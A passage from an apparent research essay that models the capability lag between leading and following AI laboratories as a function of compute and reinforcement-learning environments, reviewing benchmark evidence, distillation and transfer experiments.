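Suppose both of the follower's inputs grow fivefold a year. Its training input then also grows fivefold a year, and it reaches the leader's present level after:

lag in years = ln Y / ln 5

Values of 10, 5.0, 2.7 and 1 give lags of about 17, 12, 7 and 0 months. If the leader has three times as many environments, the lag is 14 months in the Cobb–Douglas case, 13 at r = −1 and 8 under fixed proportions. The conversion assumes only that the same training input produces equally capable models at both laboratories, and it doesn't require a scale of capability.

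Many combinations of r, E, weights and growth rates would give the average Chinese lag of seven months that Epoch AI has measured since 2023, so comparing these figures with that lag would not show which combination is right.

The fivefold rate comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), which finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown that fast since 2020. Applying it here is an assumption, because the figure describes frontier training runs rather than a follower's, and no one seems to have measured how fast any laboratory's stock of useful environments grows.

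Compute may also grow more slowly. According to the same source, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year. Laboratories can make training runs grow faster than the chip supply by giving them a larger share of chips or training for longer, but not indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that OpenAI's stock of compute has grown about 2.2-fold a year, and that each further tenfold increase adds about a year to the time between starting a project and deploying the result. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats past growth in research compute as exponential at a constant rate, though it notes that the best data cover only training.

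| Yearly growth of both inputs | Lag at Y = 10 | Lag at Y = 5.0 | Lag at Y = 2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 17 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| 2.5-fold | 30 months | 21 months | 13 months |
| 2.2-fold | 35 months | 25 months | 15 months |

So the choice of growth rate can double the estimated lag. The lag also changes if compute and environments grow at different rates. Suppose the follower's compute grows fivefold a year but its environments only double. If both sides have equal environments and r = −1, the lag rises from 7 months to between 9 and 10. Under fixed proportions, a leader with three times as many environments would be 19 months ahead instead of 8. Spreading environments evenly shortens the lag, but slow growth in their supply lengthens any remaining lag.

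### When the leader moves its budget

If compute and environments are complements, a leader with ten times its follower's compute but no more environments should buy fewer processors and more environments. At r = −1, an extra 1% of environments would raise its training input by about 0.8%, while an extra 1% of compute would raise it by only 0.2%.

Suppose one unit of compute costs $70 million and one unit of environments costs $30 million. The follower buys one of each for $100 million, which is the best mix at those prices. The leader spends $700 million on ten units of compute and $30 million on one unit of environments. It could buy 7.3 units of each for the same $730 million. That would raise its training input from 2.7 to 7.3 and its lead from 7 months to 15.

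Vendors probably couldn't supply that many environments at once. Suppose instead that the leader can add only two units of environments in the first year and has to pay double for them. It gives up $120 million of compute, which leaves it with 8.3 units of compute and three of environments. Training input still rises to 5.4, which gives the leader a lead of about 13 months. Even a slow supply of environments would restore most of the lost advantage, provided the leader can buy more and the follower can't.

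The shortage of environments reduces the value of compute only while supply is slow to respond to demand. The effect should fade sooner in software than in fields where each task needs scarce experts or a laboratory experiment.

Erdil and colleagues expected this kind of adjustment when they predicted that spending on tasks and compute would rise in proportion. But proportional spending wouldn't by itself prove that the inputs are complements, because at fixed relative prices any laboratory with this formula would keep the same mix as its budget grew, whatever the value of r.

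Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, consider what happens if supply doesn't respond at all. With a fixed amount of data, the most profitable model has a fixed size, so training it requires a fixed amount of compute. More efficient hardware then reduces what a company should spend on training. They conclude that if data already limits training runs, spending is growing faster than profit would justify. Laboratories that keep raising their compute budgets presumably don't think data limits them, or expect to overcome that limit. However, Hao and Merrill model a monopolist that gets its data free, and a real laboratory might overspend for fear of its rivals.

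### How resale, exclusivity and automation change the result

Resale pushes E towards 1. If a leader has ten times as many environments as a follower, and vendors then sell the follower most of the same files, the leader's lead at r = −1 could fall from 17 months towards 7. Leaked environments have the same effect.

Exclusive contracts raise E again, but they are expensive. Suppose vendors offer 10,000 off-the-shelf tasks at $1,000 each. A follower with $10 million buys them all. A leader with $100 million also buys them all, then spends the remaining $90 million on 18,000 to 22,500 exclusive tasks at four to five times the price. The leader has spent ten times as much for about three times as many tasks, so E is about 3. At r = −1, that gives it a lead of 13 months instead of 7.

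Automation can change both E and r. When a model can write and check good tasks, laboratories can use compute to make environments, so r rises. If every laboratory produces tasks in proportion to its compute, E rises to 10 and the compute ratio again describes the lead correctly. Followers can keep E closer to 1 by copying published pipelines and testing tasks on stronger open models.

Automation works best in coding, so r is probably higher there than in law or medicine, and a tenfold compute lead keeps more of its value.

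### Published estimates of how the inputs combine

No published estimate of r for compute and RL environments appears to exist. The nearest estimates concern pre-training, and economists usually report them as an elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − r). This is the percentage by which a buyer shifts its mix of inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

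Hao and Merrill derive such an elasticity from the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula that DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022 to predict a language model's error from its size n and its training text d. They define quality as:

q = 1 / (a/n^α + b/d^β)

This has the same structure as the illustration. If the exponents are equal, the elasticity is 1/(1 + α). Averaging the published exponents gives α ≈ 0.31, which implies an elasticity of 0.76 and r ≈ −0.31.

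With that r and equal environments, a tenfold compute lead gives a Y of 4.2 and a lag of about 11 months. Hao and Merrill also list exponents from later fits, which imply elasticities of roughly 0.74 to 0.83 and lags of 10 to 11 months, only slightly below the 12 months of the Cobb–Douglas case. They then treat size and data as perfect complements to simplify their mathematics. That is reasonable for choosing a model's size, but here it would reduce the lag from 11 months to zero.

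*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) applies the same kind of formula to compute and effective data, which are closer to the inputs at issue. It sets r at −0.2, which also gives a lag of about 11 months. But that value of r is an assumption based on scaling laws, so it isn't independent support for Hao and Merrill's figure.

Applying these numbers to RL is risky because they concern text and model size, not environments and a laboratory's compute. The Chinchilla law also assumes that the model sees each piece of text once, as *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) points out, whereas laboratories reuse RL tasks many times.

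*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested how far such reuse can go. The researchers trained Qwen models on mathematics problems, holding total training fixed while varying the number of different problems. Using each problem up to 25 times did not significantly reduce performance on new problems, but using each one 100 times led to overfitting.

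This suggests that r isn't constant. Compute can replace tasks fairly well up to a point, but badly after it. If a follower uses each task twice, a leader with ten times the compute and the same tasks can use each one 20 times, and the extra training should still be useful. If the follower already uses each task ten times, the leader would use each one 100 times, where Tan and colleagues found overfitting.

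It also matters whether E counts tasks or kinds of environment. Tan and colleagues' models improved on mathematics they hadn't seen, but barely on code or science, and the larger ones got worse at logic puzzles. In *RLVE* (2025), each environment could generate an unlimited number of problems, so tasks were never scarce. Training on more environments, from one up to 256, still improved all four models' performance on 50 environments held out of training, so more problems from the same environment couldn't substitute for a new one. r may therefore be fairly high if E counts tasks, but it is probably much lower if E counts kinds of environment.

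In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much compute improves agents in two games, with unlimited fresh levels and tests drawn from the same game as the training. They rated the agents by comparing their scores on the same levels. Each tenfold increase in training compute added 241 points to an agent's Elo rating in one game and 224 in the other. On the usual Elo scale, the stronger agent would then win about four comparisons out of five. But Zheng and colleagues argue that this pattern won't hold for arbitrary environments, since even in one of their two games the best model size did not always rise with compute.

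*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Whitfill and Wu (2025), shows how much an estimate from company data can depend on how compute is measured. Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate how far compute can replace research staff. As compute became cheaper relative to wages, the companies used much more of it per employee, which gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. Whitfill and Wu then measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could pay for. Frontier models had grown so much that each experiment had become more expensive relative to wages, and the estimated elasticity was about zero.

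If those two results applied to compute and environments, the first would give a lead of 14 months and the second would give no lead. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. Counting environments would pose a similar problem, because a laboratory's total can rise while the number that still challenge its model falls.

Their method still suggests a way to test whether environments and compute are complements or substitutes. According to Epoch AI, AI chips deliver 49% more performance per dollar each year. If the price of a useful environment stayed the same, laboratories that could buy freely would spend more on environments relative to compute if the two are complements, and less if they are substitutes. At r = −1, the ratio of environment spending to compute spending would rise by about 22% a year. At Hao and Merrill's r, it would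 rise by only about 10%, which is too little to detect because public estimates of environment spending differ by large multiples.

### What the formula leaves out

C includes compute used for different purposes. Denain and Wu (2026) report in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that research compute is used for synthetic data as well as experiments. Some of it is therefore used to make environments or to test which ones are worth using. A leader with ten times the compute would be unlikely to stay at E = 1 for long.

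E also doesn't show which skills the environments improve. As *Agent-World* added environments, its model's score rose from 7% to 47% on a web-search test, but only from 4.8% to 19.9% on a database test. Two laboratories with equal numbers of environments can therefore have very different strengths. Under the formula, more compute also never does harm, but a model that trains longer against a faulty verifier can get worse.

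Better algorithms would shorten the lags. Hao and Merrill use an Epoch AI estimate that training methods become three times as efficient each year. If the follower gained at that rate on top of fivefold growth in both inputs, a 17-month lag would shrink to 10 months, and a 7-month lag to 4. Distillation would shorten them further.

However, a follower needs a training run to copy the leader's methods, and in an example Ho gave for Epoch AI, that run takes perhaps three months. Such a follower would still be some months behind even in the fixed-proportions case, where the formula gives no lag.

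## Whether measured gaps follow compute or environments

If compute mainly sets the gap, a follower should trail by a similar number of months in every field, because processors help with all of them, and the lag should grow as the compute ratio grows. If environments mainly set it, a follower should be close to the leader in coding, where tasks are plentiful, and far behind in fields such as law, where they are scarce. Both predictions are inexact because a leader with ten times the compute can spend most of it on one field. Only large and consistent differences between fields would therefore be strong evidence for environments.

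Most measurements compare open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed ones. This is a reasonable stand-in for comparing followers with leaders, because the best open models of 2026 came mostly from Chinese laboratories with less compute.

### The overall lag

Epoch AI measured how far open models lag behind closed ones on its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model available and found the last date on which no closed model had been significantly better. The average lag was four months, compared with three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

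Epoch AI's significance test was lenient. It recalculated the index many times on resampled scores and counted an open model as having caught up if the model came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When an open model had to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier. Their margins of error overlap, so the lenient rule could treat them as equals.

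The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a longer lag. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April on nine benchmarks in five fields, giving each field equal weight. It used a method from school testing, which estimates a student's ability and each question's difficulty together. If a model has capability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance of success is:

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

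On CAISI's benchmarks, DeepSeek's V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months older. GPT-5.5, released the same week as V4 Pro, had about 14 times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, however, V4 Pro looked as good as models only two months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it couldn't have picked them because V4 Pro did badly on them.

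The measured gap for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 also depends on the choice of tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model about level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis index and matched the model with GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older.

*How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analyzes 17 benchmarks, suggests a reason for such differences. For each benchmark, it measures the time between a closed model first passing a score, usually a multiple of 5%, and an open model passing the same score. This lag was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't easily train on. Both lags had grown since January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1.

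The Chinese models look much closer in The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put the best of them just 3% behind on the LiveBench benchmark in October, down from about 9% in May. The 3% is the difference between scores of 81.1 and 83.4, so it doesn't measure how many months separate the models. Leaders that already score above 80% also have little room to pull further ahead on the same test.

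### Lags by field

Lambert (2026) points out in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that a single figure also hides which capabilities a follower has matched. Cybersecurity has the most careful measurements. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. It also had them attack a simulated company network, a 32-step job that would take an expert about 20 hours. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds a cyber index and a test of spatial reasoning, in which models look at photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

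| Field | Measured by | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, short tasks | AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–5 months |
| Cybersecurity, network attack | AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Cybersecurity, combined index | Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Furniture assembly | Epoch AI, September 2026 | Leading open models | About 7 months |

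The furniture-assembly result fits the view that gaps follow compute. Vendors have little obvious reason to build environments for furniture assembly, yet the lag there is about the same as in cybersecurity, which has many public practice tasks.

The longer lag on the network attack could support either view, because long tasks are harder to build and also take more compute to train on. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. It also couldn't tell whether models stalled because they lacked cyber skill or because they lost track of a long plan. AISI's overall estimate of the lag, four to seven months, was shorter than the six to ten months it had measured for open models released between January and September 2025.

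On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 46%, Claude Opus 4.6 at 63% and GPT-5.5 at 79%. A reader commenting on *How far behind are open models* worked out that an official score of about 40% would have put V4 Pro level with closed models from five months earlier. CAISI averages the scores differently from the official ranking, so five months is only a rough estimate of the gap.

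If environments determine the gap, followers should do best in coding. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (July 2026) reported that a follower's model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, had beaten Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). The ranking came from Arena, where people vote between two models' answers.

CAISI's evaluations are less favorable. CAISI used SWE-bench Verified, the public set of GitHub bugs, and PortBench, its own unpublished test. In PortBench, a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language, and hidden tests check the result.

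| Model | SWE-bench Verified | PortBench |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 75% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 90% | 80% |

GLM-5.2 is six points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test and 36 behind on the private one. Z.ai had placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but on PortBench it was well below the older Opus 4.6. Plentiful coding tasks therefore seem to have brought GLM-5.2 close to the leaders on familiar kinds of problem but not on unfamiliar ones. It can still be useful to customers. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) thought Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, could do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic had built its revenue.

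A week after the Arena result, British and American evaluators published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They asked Kimi K3 to attack 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. It never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 flaws. In the network attack, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. The assessment gives no lag in months, but the same model was clearly ahead in one kind of programming and far behind in another.

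The environment view predicts the longest lags in professional work, where the evidence is thinnest. *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark from Mercor, contains 480 tasks written by investment bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers. In January 2026 the best model completed 24.0% of them. Mercor's *APEX newsletter* later listed Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4% and three Anthropic models at 69% to 76%. These scores can't be compared directly with January's because Mercor changed the tasks and scoring in September. For example, the new version no longer rewards noncommittal answers, as Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*.

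Mercor had also published the original tasks with their rubrics and model answers, so developers could have trained on them. No one seems to have published a lag in months for office or professional work, so the environment view's clearest prediction remains untested.

### Whether the lag follows the compute ratio

Ho thought the capability gap between Chinese and American laboratories had stayed about the same because the overall compute gap had too, though he called this a weak guess. In his Epoch AI article, he noted that the gap in training compute had grown somewhat, and that the best models were not always those trained with the most compute.

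Training compute and capability are only loosely connected in Epoch AI's table of estimates. xAI's Grok 4 took about 86 times as much training compute as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which came out six and a half months later and scored slightly higher on the Capabilities Index. GPT-5, released a month after Grok 4, also scored higher with about an eighth of Grok 4's compute. The figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, and none of the three estimates includes compute spent on experiments. Still, if capability depended only on training compute, and that compute grew fivefold a year, an 86-fold ratio would imply a lag of nearly three years.

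Meta, one of the world's largest buyers of AI chips, released Muse Spark in April 2026. Its score of 155.1 put it about two months behind the closed frontier, while Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind by the same calculation. Meta's smaller gap would be expected if gaps follow compute, though the margins of error are wide. But Meta can also afford more tasks than Moonshot, so the comparison doesn't show whether compute or environments explain the difference.

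New restrictions may not help separate the effects of compute from those of environments. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware warned that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. If the lag grows, lost compute and lost access to American models' outputs will both be possible causes.

### Other explanations for a short lag

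Distillation can make a follower look as if it has good environments in some fields and poor ones in others. Ho gives the example of DeepSeek-R1 and a small Qwen model trained on its answers. R1 scored 97.3% on a mathematics test and 71.5% on graduate-level science questions. The small model scored 83.9% and 33.8%, and guessing would have earned about 25% on the science questions. The small model thus gained most of R1's skill in mathematics but little of its scientific knowledge, even though R1 was the teacher for both.

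Something similar may have happened with Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, and argues that K3's weak cyber results fit the accusation. One possible explanation is that the public versions of American models have safeguards that block many requests for cyberattacks, so a laboratory copying their answers would get plenty of web pages but few working exploits. The evaluators switched off some of these safeguards, so they measured skills that a follower could not easily copy.

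This explanation is plausible, and it would make K3's uneven results poor evidence about its environments. In September the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers more broadly of extracting capabilities from American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Neither accusation establishes how much of any model's ability came from copying.

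Followers can also copy methods. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, and Epoch AI roughly estimates that R1 took a tenth of o1's training compute. Once OpenAI had shown that large-scale RL could teach a model to reason, other laboratories knew what to try. Similarly, Ho notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing DeepMind's protein-folding program AlphaFold 2 within seven months. Neither case required the follower to have better environments than the leader.

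Training aimed at particular benchmarks also shortens measured lags. This would explain why followers do better on public tests than on private ones. Some of that difference may be measurement error, though, because evaluators who want to keep their questions private often run Chinese models through outside companies, and faults in those companies' software can lower the scores.

Leaders may also train their models for benchmarks. Mercor lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 83.5% on the public version of Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, but 47.5% on Mercor's own extension. GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.6 drop by about as much. The extension may be harder, but if it isn't, a lag on the public version is a gap between two models that were both trained for the test.

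Finally, leaders don't always release their best models. If a leader uses a model internally for three months before release, a follower that appears four months behind is really seven months behind. Epoch AI gives this as one reason its estimate may be too short.

A short lag has many possible causes, so it doesn't by itself show that environments have made up for a lack of compute. The evidence would be better if a follower caught up only in the fields where it had bought environments, did so on private tests, and had no access to a stronger model's answers in those fields. No published comparison meets all three conditions.

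### How far training in one environment carries over

Controlled experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can test the same model before and after training. They also show how many environments a follower needs. If training on accounting tasks also improves a model's legal work, the follower can buy one set of environments for both fields.

Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) reports the most detailed experiment on professional work. Researchers from Mercor and the open-source training project SkyRL trained Qwen3.5, an open model from Alibaba with 397 billion parameters, on 1,928 expert-written tasks in consulting, banking and law. Each task takes place in a simulated company with its own documents, spreadsheets, chat and email. The model's score on the 480 original APEX-Agents tasks rose from 16.11% to 27.29%. The training tasks shared no simulated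 companies or prompts with these test tasks.

The company sells these training tasks off the shelf, so it benefits if customers believe they work. However, it published the training script, the trained models and records of the tests, so others can check the result. At the usual price of $200 to $2,000 each, 1,928 tasks would cost between about $400,000 and $3.9 million, which many followers can afford.

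The 11-point gain shows that what the model learned applied to new cases, but those cases came from the same professions and had the same format, so the researchers tried the model in other settings. With a different set of tools, it kept most of its improvement on the 480 tasks, and it also improved on Terminal-Bench. On two tests of academic knowledge and reasoning, any change was within the margin of error. The training therefore seems to have made the model a better agent without making it better at answering hard questions.

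A smaller Qwen model, with 35 billion parameters, kept more of its improvement with the other tools and on Terminal-Bench than the larger model did. During training it had come to rely on writing code, which is useful almost anywhere, while the larger model continued to use the special tools in Mercor's environments. What a model learns may therefore depend on how it solves the tasks as well as on which tasks it gets.

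Mercor concludes that data mattered more than algorithms, because the best single change to the training method added 3.9 points, while training as a whole added 10 to 12. But those 10 to 12 points also required compute. To measure the value of the tasks, the researchers would have had to compare runs with equal compute and different numbers of tasks. Some of the improvement also came from fixing faulty tools and other software problems, which raised the smaller model's average reward from 22.7% to 28.7% before any training.

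In January, Mercor (2026) ran an earlier version of the experiment with 874 tasks set in 50 simulated companies, and the score of another open model nearly doubled. Mercor (2026) reported in February that with about 2,000 tasks, the model had taken first place in corporate law on Mercor's ranking. The comparison exaggerated the model's improvement in legal expertise, because some of the gain came from learning to keep looking for files, a useful but separate skill. Before training, the model had often given up and said that it couldn't find the right ones.

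Surge AI, which also sells environments, tested whether training transferred to benchmarks built by others. It trained a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model on office and computer tasks, first with worked examples and then with RL.

| Test | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Unseen tasks from Surge's own collection | 17.3 |
| Toolathlon (work with several programs) | 9.6 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 5.3 |
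| BFCL-V4 (choosing and calling software functions) | 3.5 |

The model improved on all three outside tests, but its largest gain there was about half its gain on Surge's own tasks. Even that gain may not show transfer to very different tasks, since Surge named its training collection after Toolathlon and presumably designed it for similar work. The tests also use different scales, which makes the gains hard to compare exactly.

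Independent evidence also indicates that variety matters. *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, from the open research project OpenThoughts-Agent, reports more than 100 experiments on how to choose training examples for agents. A Qwen model trained on the final set of 100,000 examples averaged 44.8% on seven benchmarks. But the project fine-tuned the model on examples instead of using RL, so the results may not carry over to environments.

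In the 2025 experiments, training on DeepSeek's generated tasks helped V3.2 use unfamiliar tools, but training on Tan and colleagues' mathematics problems barely helped with code or science. Training seems to transfer best between tasks that require the same way of working, such as searching files or calling tools, and poorly to tasks that require different knowledge.

Transfer between professions makes a large difference to a follower's costs. Suppose a follower wants to cover 50 professions and needs $2 million worth of tasks for each. Without transfer, it has to spend $100 million. If each collection of tasks also worked for four related professions, it would need only ten collections, for $20 million. The published experiments don't show transfer that strong.

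Broad transfer would also weaken the argument that environments limit progress. Both the leader and the follower could cover most work with a modest collection of environments, so the leader's extra compute would matter more. A follower gains most from an intermediate level of transfer, where training in the few environments it buys carries over to many tasks, but a leader with ten times the compute still runs out of useful tasks.
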